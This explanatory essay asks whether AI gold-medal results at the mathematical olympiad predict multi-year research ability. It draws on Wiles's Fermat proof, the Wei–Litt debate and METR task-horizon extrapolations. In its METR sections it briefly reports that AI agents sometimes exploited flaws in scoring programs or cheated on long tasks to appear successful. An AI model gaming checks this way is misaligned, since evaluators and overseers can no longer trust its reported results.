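# Does AI success on olympiad problems extend to multi-year research programs in mathematics?

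## What separates an olympiad problem from a research program?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which secondary-school students from more than 100 countries try to solve six hard problems over two days. AI systems first reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and a year later the best solved all six problems. Professional mathematicians mostly work on research programs, connected bodies of work that last months or years, in which they build up definitions, lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones) and methods toward a distant goal. Inferring research ability from olympiad success requires knowing what the olympiad leaves out, and much of that follows from its rules.

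### The olympiad and its scores

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, or about 90 minutes a problem. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. They write complete proofs, and coordinators from the host organisation agree with the contestant's team leader on a mark from 0 to 7 for each one, following a marking scheme that the jury approved before the contest. About half of the contestants win a medal, but very few get a perfect score of 42. Seven of 666 did in 2026, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

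In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, became the first AI entry to come near a gold medal at the IMO, solving four problems for 28 points, one point short. Luong and Lockhart (2025) recall in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first had to translate the problems by hand into formal languages, and that the computation then ran for two to three days, longer than the students had. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think worked directly from the official problem texts, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and finished within the time limit. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, and IMO coordinators graded its work.

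OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that worked without tools or internet access. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former IMO medalists, rather than the IMO, graded those proofs. The model did not answer the sixth problem. Thirty-five points was exactly the gold cutoff that year, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

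That remaining gap closed in July 2026. According to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored a perfect 42 at the Shanghai olympiad. Huawei's system Celia matched it. The organizers gave companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and set a time limit for submissions. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems, though the researchers organized the grading themselves. Weaker models still struggled in those tests. Eighteen runs paired a model below the frontier with software that let it work through many steps, and Problem 3 went unsolved in all of them. An Nvidia system built on openly released models won gold with 30 points, where the cutoff was 29 according to the British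 Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

Like the students, all of these systems could rely on certain facts before reading the exam. Countries must submit a solution with every proposed problem, so a proof exists. Proposals should stay within pre-university mathematics, so school-level tools are enough. The regulations set no maximum length for a solution, but the intended proofs are short because the jury chooses problems for teenagers who will write by hand for four and a half hours. (OpenAI's model was wordier than necessary, and some of its solutions ran to between five and ten pages.) A contestant can drop an approach that starts to require a graduate-level theorem or fifty pages of cases, because the jury is unlikely to have set a problem that needs either. Results also come quickly, and in 2026 the medal boundaries were public three days after the second paper.

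Readers cannot tell from a problem's wording whether it carries such assurances. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, and a public list tracks which ones are still open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that one of them, number 397, turned out to be a problem from China's 2012 olympiad team selection test. Whether people treated the question as an exam exercise or a research problem depended on what they knew about it.

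### A research program: Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is as easy to state as any olympiad problem. Around 1637 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvelous proof, which the margin was too narrow to hold, but nobody ever found it. A large German cash prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in the first year alone, by Anthropic's count. Mathematicians settled many exponents one at a time or in groups, and by 1993 computer calculations had confirmed the theorem for every n up to four million, but infinitely many exponents remained.

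The approach that led to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from a different part of number theory. An elliptic curve is, roughly, the set of solutions of an equation with y² on one side and a cubic polynomial in x on the other, such as y² = x³ − x. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to develop the idea that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular". This means that the numbers of solutions of the curve's equation modulo each prime match the coefficients of a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. The conjecture had no visible connection with Fermat's Last Theorem.

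In 1984 the German mathematician Gerhard Frey suggested a link between Fermat's Last Theorem and the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. Small exponents were already settled, so it was enough to rule out a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p of 5 or more. Frey supposed that such a solution existed and used its numbers to write down the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). He argued that this curve would be too strange to be modular. If he was right, anyone who proved the conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because every elliptic curve with rational coefficients would then be modular and Frey's curve could not exist. His suggestion proved nothing by itself and would have earned no points at an olympiad, but the later proof depends on it.

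His argument also had a gap. Jean-Pierre Serre, in Paris, worked out exactly which statement would fill it, and in 1986 Kenneth Ribet, at Berkeley, proved that statement. Every modular form has a "level", a whole number that indicates how complicated its symmetry is. Ribet showed that if Frey's curve were modular, there would also have to be a modular form of a certain kind at level 2, and mathematicians already knew that no such form exists. Ribet's theorem is an intermediate lemma in the finished proof, but it was a major piece of research in its own right, and it relied on a specialized literature that few mathematicians could read.

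Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, heard of Ribet's result in the summer of 1986 and then worked on the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture for seven years, almost entirely in secret. He needed to prove it only for semistable curves, a better-behaved class that includes Frey's curve.

Much of Wiles's starting material came from other people. Results of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell from around 1980 implied that the part of a curve's data attached to the prime 3 usually comes from a modular form. Barry Mazur had developed a theory that describes every way of extending such partial data to a fuller set. Nobody had proved that all the suitable extensions also come from modular forms, and doing so became the core of Wiles's work. Where the method failed for the prime 3, he switched to the prime 5, using a second curve that has the same data at 5 and to which the argument at 3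 applies.

That core is an example of theory building, which means creating new concepts and general results that others can reuse, beyond proving one given statement. Wiles's method has had many applications, though Fermat's Last Theorem itself has few. In a 2001 paper, Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor extended the method to all elliptic curves with rational coefficients, completing the proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture.

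Wiles presented his proof in a three-day series of lectures in June 1993, and several mathematicians then began checking the manuscript intensively. According to Anthropic's account, a question from one of them two months into the check exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent about a year trying to close it, at first alone and then with Taylor, his former student. He was close to giving up when, in September 1994, he saw that an approach he had discarded earlier would repair the argument. The proof appeared in May 1995 as two papers totaling 129 pages, one by Wiles and a shorter one by Wiles and Taylor.

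For that year, nobody knew whether the gap in Wiles's proof could be closed. An olympiad contestant who is stuck knows that a solution exists and that a student could find it in a few hours. After seven years of work, Wiles could not tell whether the missing piece was a page of argument or another theory. He also could not have known in 1986 that the conjecture was provable with the tools of his day, and many of his colleagues thought it was out of reach.

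### Lean, formalization, agents and tokens

Wiles missed the 1993 gap when he checked his own proof, and it was found only because an expert reader asked the right question. Proof assistants can do part of this checking. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in it. Writing a statement and its proof in such a language is called formalization. It is laborious because proofs written for people skip obvious steps and cite earlier papers, while Lean requires every step, and any cited result missing from its libraries has to be formalized too.

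When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof. Formalization thus lets a machine quickly check whether a proof is correct. It offers no similar check on a suggestion like Frey's, whose worth became clear only as other people built on it. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a formal proof of Wiles's theorem in 2026.

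A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. Since a model's reasoning is text, the number of tokens roughly measures how much work the model did. An agent is a model that uses tools to take many actions. For example, it might run a program, read the error message, change a file and try again. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and directs, usually to handle a narrower part of the job.

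### Working time, elapsed time and proof length

A proof can be long in the labor it requires, the calendar time it takes, or the number of pages it fills. These go together for an olympiad student, who finishes an hour or two of work in an hour or two and writes a page or two. In research and in AI systems, a proof can be long in one sense and short in another.

Working time is the amount of labor a task takes, while elapsed time is how long it takes by the calendar. Adding workers can shorten elapsed time without reducing the labor. Evaluators of AI often report a model's task horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Nvidia's system at the 2026 olympiad, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), shortened elapsed time by starting each problem with 384 separate attempts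 at a proof in parallel. Models then judged every attempt 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full credit. Otherwise it sent the most promising attempts back for revision with the criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The proofs it submitted were all ready within 100 minutes of the start of their session, but producing them took about 707 million tokens and 1,464 hours of chip time, equal to 61 days on a single chip.

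Chip-hours do not convert into human hours at any fixed rate, and adding more does not always help. The team kept the search running after the contest. After nearly eight and a half hours, it found a better solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7, compared with 1 for the official entry. The solution to Problem 3 did not improve, although the same extra time was available.

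Wiles worked almost entirely alone, so his elapsed years were also working years. Assuming an ordinary 2,000 hours a year, the seven years to 1993 come to about 14,000 hours, compared with the hour and a half a contestant has for an olympiad problem. For most of the 358 years between Fermat's margin note and the published proof, the theory that the proof needed did not exist, and few people were doing anything that would lead to it. The number of years a problem has stood open is therefore weak evidence of how much work it requires. A problem can stay open for decades despite steady effort by specialists, or because hardly anyone tries it.

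Proof length is also a poor measure of the work involved. The joint paper by Taylor and Wiles, which supplied the missing step, takes up about 20 of the 129 pages, but finding that step took a year. Length depends, too, on how much the writer can cite instead of proving. The 129 pages rely on decades of published results. Claude's formal proof follows a simplified version of the same argument but has to include proofs of whatever it needs that Lean's main library lacks, and it is 13 million lines long.

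## Why was the 2025 olympiad result read in opposite ways?

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the gold-medal score of the company's model in July 2025 a "moon landing moment". Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quoted the phrase skeptically in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, found the result "immensely impressive" but denied that it meant AI was close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The two sides mostly agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about what solving 90-minute problems implies for work that takes years.

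### The ladder of solving times

Alexander Wei, one of the three OpenAI researchers behind the model, argued in his social media announcement that the success would extend to longer work. He ranked four sets of problems by "reasoning time horizon", roughly how long a top human solver needs for one problem, and pointed out that AI had progressed from the shortest to the longest. The first four rows below are his, and the last three extend his scale in the same tenfold steps.

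| Human time per problem | What takes about that long |
|---|---|
| 0.1 minutes | a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems |
| 1 minute | a problem from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions |
| 10 minutes | a question on the AIME, an American exam with 15 questions in three hours |
| 100 minutes | an IMO problem |
| 1,000 minutes | two working days |
| 10,000 minutes | one month of work |
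| 100,000 minutes | ten months of work |

A work year of 2,000 hours is 120,000 minutes, or 1,200 times the 100 minutes counted for an IMO problem. That is about three more tenfold increases in task length. Wiles's seven years come to 840,000 minutes, a little under four increases. AI had already made three. Wei told Scientific American that a year and a half or two years earlier, his field was still working on grade-school problems. At that pace, models would handle tasks that take a work year some time in 2027. That date is only an extrapolation from these figures. Wei's own claim was less specific: "As AI improves, you can expand the time horizon of tasks."

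Wei had other reasons for optimism. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. This method, called reinforcement learning, had worked best where a program could check a final number against the right answer, but olympiad proofs need a skilled grader. Wei said his team had gone beyond clear-cut rewards, using general-purpose methods rather than ones built for mathematics. If so, the same training might work for other tasks that only experts can judge, including most research. His colleague Sheryl Hsu added that letting the model think for hours instead of minutes "gave surprising gains".

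Wei could also point to a forecast of his own that had been too low. In 2021 his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, asked him to predict AI's score on the MATH problems in July 2025. He guessed 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By that month, models were earning gold-medal scores on the olympiad.

The ladder works as a forecast, though, only if human solving time measures difficulty on a single scale, which Litt doubts. He observes that a professional mathematician would often need longer than a student to solve an olympiad problem, because the student has trained on a limited set of techniques and the professional would try everything. The same problem can therefore be on different rungs for different people. The rungs are also approximate. Wei put grade-school problems at six seconds in his announcement and at "a second or two" in the interview, which moves the lowest rung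 by half a step or more.

A bigger assumption is that only length changes from one rung to the next. All four of Wei's sets consist of exam problems with known solutions, so the ladder gives no data on tasks where the solver has to choose the question, learn a new literature or find out whether an answer exists. Solving time also excludes the student's years of training before the 90 minutes, while a mathematician's years on a research program include much of the learning it requires.

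### The mathematicians' objections

In a response that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on July 21, Litt compared the same 90 minutes per problem with the months or years that high-quality research takes. He thought AI was held back by difficulty with long context (keeping a large body of material in view at once), long-term planning and consistency, and by unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He described these as "many of the same obstructions" that kept AI from doing other jobs. He did not claim to be certain of the list, and said some of the problems might be solved soon or might already have been. He advised against "over-indexing on recent (amazing) progress".

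He developed the argument in an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, published on January 29, 2026, half a year after the olympiad. "No task that takes a human six months can the models do," he said. Once they could do software engineering at that scale, he would not be surprised if they also did high-quality mathematics, because "I don't think there's anything special about math in this regard."

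Litt's position is unusual for a sceptic because he tied research ability to a general capability and did not argue that mathematics needs a human gift. His view would be wrong if AI could do good research long before, or long after, it could do six-month software tasks.

His interviewer, Greg Burnham, noted a tension with Litt's other statement that models lacked good ideas, since more working time does not obviously supply them. Litt agreed, but said that new techniques may be many old ones put together, and that time is at least one of the ingredients. In his own work, he came across a problem in a talk in 2016, failed to solve it, kept it in mind and solved it in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had proved only in 2023. He was not sure that he would have recognized what he needed if he had thought about the problem alone for a hundred years. On this account, some of the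 eight years went into learning and some into waiting for other people's work, and neither corresponds easily to a rung of Wei's ladder.

Riehl compared the lengths more sharply, noting that a problem at the frontier can take nine years, while the whole exam takes nine hours. In working time that is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 steps of Wei's ladder. Wei saw the gap as a few more steps of the same kind, while Riehl saw it as a reason not to worry. She also objected that the contest was unequal, since AI developers often have a model write many solutions and submit the best one. Students working as a team could do the same, and would probably score higher.

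She quoted Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, who had an IMO gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate and found himself "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". His remark is good evidence about people, but an 18-year-old medalist has not yet done the years of reading that research requires, while language models had already absorbed much of the mathematical literature. The question for AI models is whether they can use that knowledge.

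### Five claims inside the doubt

These objections contain at least five independent claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a system that wrote ten thousand correct pages using only familiar techniques would refute the claims about length and error but would have no bearing on the claim about theory building.

#### Length

The claim is that AI systems cannot sustain one piece of work for months. It covers the first two items on Litt's list, long context and long-term planning. Measured task horizons are direct evidence about the claim, although evaluators measure them mostly on software tasks. Success on projects that require a lot of labor would also be evidence against it.

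#### Accumulating error

One false step can ruin a proof, so a longer argument gives a model more chances to fail. Litt described this as a matter of consistency. Riehl had tried proving things in conversation with chatbots and found their arguments mostly correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she asked made the same mistake about idempotents (operations that have the same effect whether done once or twice) in her field, infinite-dimensional category theory.

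Riehl's example is one mathematician's experience with the chatbots of 2025, and Wei maintained that OpenAI's olympiad model could write long proofs without mistakes. Many attempts and many judges help when models go wrong in different ways, but her example raises the possibility that models share a false belief and so may approve each other's errors. Riehl's remedy was a proof assistant, and she wanted AI to work on her own problems only if she could have the results formally verified.

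#### Specialist knowledge

One reason for doubt is that skill on widely taught material may not carry over to fields that few people understand. Litt told Epoch AI that a model asked to prove something in algebraic geometry mostly searched the literature for the statement or a close relative, then added perhaps one or two steps of reasoning. He said a graduate student who knew as much would do far more with it. Models did better at proving inequalities. He guessed that developers had more training data for these, and models can also test ideas about them by writing code.

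Litt thought that wide knowledge also distorts tests. A person who needs an intermediate lemma has to guess that such a result might exist and then prove it, which takes reasoning, while a model that has memorized the literature may simply recall it. Burnham reported a result consistent with this. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard problems, rates each problem for background, execution and creativity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background or execution, but the creativity rating made no difference to its scores. Either the model was as good at creative problems as at others, or the rating picked out problems that require creativity only from people. Litt and Burnham leaned toward the second explanation.

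#### Theory building

This claim was not on the July list, but it became Litt's main reservation. He told Epoch AI he was waiting to see an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, the development of a theory, or a technique with no precursor he could find. He had seen none of them. He had been surprised that models learned to apply known techniques reliably.

He said people "make friends with" a new object by working out examples and special cases until they have intuitions about it. A model could read a paper on a new kind of space, but in his view it could not build up that familiarity without a new round of training. He also suggested recognizing a new idea by waiting five years and counting the results that other people have proved with it.

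#### Lack of quick checks

Litt's "unclear rewards" refers to the difficulty of training a system when nobody can soon tell whether it did well. Wei thought the olympiad result was progress on this problem. Skeptics replied that olympiad proofs are a mild case, because experts agree on a grade within hours and a computer could in principle check a formal version. Judging a new definition or research direction, such as Frey's suggestion, takes far longer. Litt added that a theorem's main value lies in the understanding gained by proving it, and that papers convey this understanding badly. Developers therefore have few written examples of it to train on. Evidence that AI can do this kind of work has to come from research whose quality takes a long time to judge.

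### What the doubters have said since

In the January interview, Litt still rated the open problems that AI had solved as comparable to easy or middling olympiad problems. In March 2025 he had bet Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI training company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, at about the cost of a human expert. He offered three-to-one odds, which are fair if his chance of losing is 25%. In the interview he said 25% seemed perhaps a little low.

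A month later Litt expected to lose. In a February essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He doubted that any part of research was "intrinsically inaccessible to models", though he said it was still unclear how well they could find analogies and guiding philosophies. Also in February, mathematicians set ten research-level questions for a challenge called First Proof and gave entrants a week to solve them with AI. Models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Litt's post on the results, in which he called it "very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer."

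He conceded the bet in August 2026, more than three years early. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but he expected one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said he had misjudged the speed of progress and had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the high-quality work that models were doing was "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He said models still lacked many of the skills that people use, but were strong enough in other ways to do without them.

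On any of the five claims, a doubter may be right that AI lacks some human ability but wrong that it cannot get the result.

His reservations then narrowed. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk from the same month, Litt (2026) said that some autonomous results had a "last mile" flavor because they finished off problems after deep recent work by other people. Different groups also kept solving the same problems. In *Daniel Litt*, an interview that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published on September 1, Li and Litt (2026) discuss an AI solution to an old Erdős problem that impressed Litt. They still count intuition, theory building and finding the right questions among the things models do poorly.

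In *A beginning for mathematics*, dated September 13, Litt (2026) wrote that AI systems "are autonomously resolving major open questions" and that he expected the trend to last another year. He thought models "arguably underperform us at theory-building, asking questions, exposition", but advised his colleagues not to build their profession around those gaps, since models improve faster than universities adapt. In fourteen months he went from warning against too much excitement to planning for machines that surpass people at most or all of mathematics.

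Other mathematicians were also changing their views. After OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on October 6, Tim Santens wrote in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he had considered one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. In the January interview, Litt had put the chance that anyone would prove it within ten years at about 15%. He had also predicted that AI would autonomously solve none of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in that time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, so whether the second prediction failed depends on whether the proof counts as autonomous. Alpöge released the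 proof in Lean, without a conventional paper in English. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, the kind of verification Riehl had asked for in 2025.

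## What do task-horizon measurements show, and can they be extended to years?

Wei's ladder and Litt's remark about six-month tasks both use the time a task takes a person as a measure of how hard it is for AI. METR, a nonprofit research group, began measuring AI systematically in this way in March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% task horizon. METR's chart plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, and the points have risen roughly exponentially. If the rise continued at its latest pace, the horizon would reach one year of human work in autumn 2028. The reliability of this projection depends on the data behind it.

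### How METR measures a horizon

METR keeps a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).

METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) put the usual number at about four attempts per task. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and nine hours, the geometric mean is three hours and the ordinary average is five. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks, in some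 cases because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

AI models then try the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets tools, limits on tokens and time, and six separate attempts at every task. Staff check whether apparent successes came from exploiting flaws in the scoring program and correct the scores if they did.

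For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number a reflects the model's general ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. METR chooses the a and b that best fit the model's successes and failures. Other curves are possible, such as one that assumes a constant risk of failure per hour of work. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b). At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is t = 2^((a − 1.39)/b). If b is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes five-hour tasks half the time would complete one-hour tasks about 80% of the time.

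The fitted curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks also affect the 80% horizon. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also a poor guide to whether a model will complete any particular two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start with little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.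 Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

### From the first suite to the November 2026 figures

The first suite had 170 tasks, and the longest horizon measured on it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 to make version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

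Changing the tasks raised the measured horizons of recent models and lowered those of older ones, which made the trend steeper. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

| Models released | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
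| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the top row uses their old scores in both columns. The doubling time depends much more on the starting year than on the task suite.

Version 1.1 soon had too few tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

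*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports results that include harder and longer tasks. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, on the new tasks with checkable answers. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse.

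The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Reaching 27 hours 20 months later took 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different task suites.

Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, show how hard these numbers are to judge in the moment. In January 2026 she guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The November figure was close to her original guess, though it was measured on tasks that did not exist when she made that guess.

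### Extending the line to a work year

If the horizon keeps doubling every d months, it will reach a length of L hours after d × log₂(L/27) months. The table below gives the waiting times from November 2026, counting a work month as 167 hours and a work year as 2,000. The last row is for the 14,000 hours that Wiles worked up to 1993.

| Task length | Hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
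|---|---|---|---|---|
| one work month | 167 | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| one work year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| five work years | 10,000 | 8.5 | 31 months (June 2029) | 60 months (November 2031) |
| seven work years | 14,000 | 9.0 | 32 months (August 2029) | 63 months (February 2032) |

Going from one work year to seven takes fewer than three doublings, or about ten months at the faster pace. Exponential growth makes the longest tasks look close together in time, which is the main reason people who trust the trend expect so much so soon. The projected date for a work year is still later than 2027, the date implied by the pace of Wei's ladder.

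The table is only arithmetic, but it shows that an error in the starting horizon matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon were a tenth of 27 hours, models would need 3.3 more doublings, which would take one extra year at 3.6 months each. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings wide, or about 13 months of progress. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about eight months if the 80% horizon is a fifth as long. An error in the doubling time multiplies every wait, so moving from 3.6 months to seven nearly doubles them all.

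The doubling time for task horizons has already changed once, from about seven months over the long run to about half that, and no theory implies that it will now stay constant. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the version 1.1 data. The models match the data equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

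The line could also bend because doublings at different lengths are not equally hard. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and Wei's ladder makes the same assumption by treating every tenfold increase as one step. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rose almost steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This finding makes some of the early progress on METR's chart less impressive but gives some support to extrapolation above half an hour, at least over the lengths that the suite covers. It provides no data about tasks that take 2,000 hours.

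Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which relies on quick checks. If longer tasks more often lack such checks, progress on them could slow even while the horizon on checkable tasks keeps doubling.

Testing the line at a work year would take 8,000 hours of skilled labor for four attempts at a single task. Timing people on 31 such tasks, the number of long tasks in version 1.1, would take 248,000 hours, or 124 work years. The participants would need at least a year to finish, and the horizon would double more than three times while they worked. Any measured horizon of a year will therefore probably rely on estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

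### How well the numbers hold up

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it usually comes from a handful of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data without this assumption, accounting for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and METR's guesses for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

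The horizons themselves were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

The doubling time is more reliable because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every point on the chart moves up or down by the same distance and the slope doesn't change. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope, and the reanalysis identified one possible error of this kind. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times would be too short for an ordinary professional, and the error would be larger for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this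 and asked METR for the data.

METR has corrected such an error before. In a March note, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the chart understates progress because METR requires the same success rate at every task length. People also fail more often at long tasks, so a model could match them on a 100-hour project while succeeding less than half the time. This is a fair point about comparing models with people, but it matters less for predicting whether a model will finish a particular proof.

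The largest uncertainty for mathematics is that METR's tasks are mostly software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. We therefore cannot infer the horizon for proving theorems from a software horizon of 27 hours.

The events of 2026 suggest a wide gap between measured task horizons and AI's ability to do research mathematics. METR published its 27-hour estimate on November 20, the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison is loose because Alpöge and Claude worked on that proof together, whereas METR measures models on their own. Litt's pairing of high-quality mathematics with six-month software tasks allows a closer comparison. Such tasks take about 1,000 hours, and the measured horizon was still 5.2 doublings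 short of that in November, although Litt had already conceded his bet in August. By METR's measure, then, AI achieved the mathematics before it could do the software tasks.

Even within software, the length of task a model can manage varies with how easily it can check its own progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that when progress was easy to verify, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Five months before METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, agents could already do some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. A proof in Lean offers the same kind of feedback. It also leaves less room for cheating, which METR found in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

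### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

METR warns that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when the researchers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Data from AI companies in the autumn of 2026 showed that the difference can be large.

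In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up on November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

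The two announcements are compatible, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take a few hours. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

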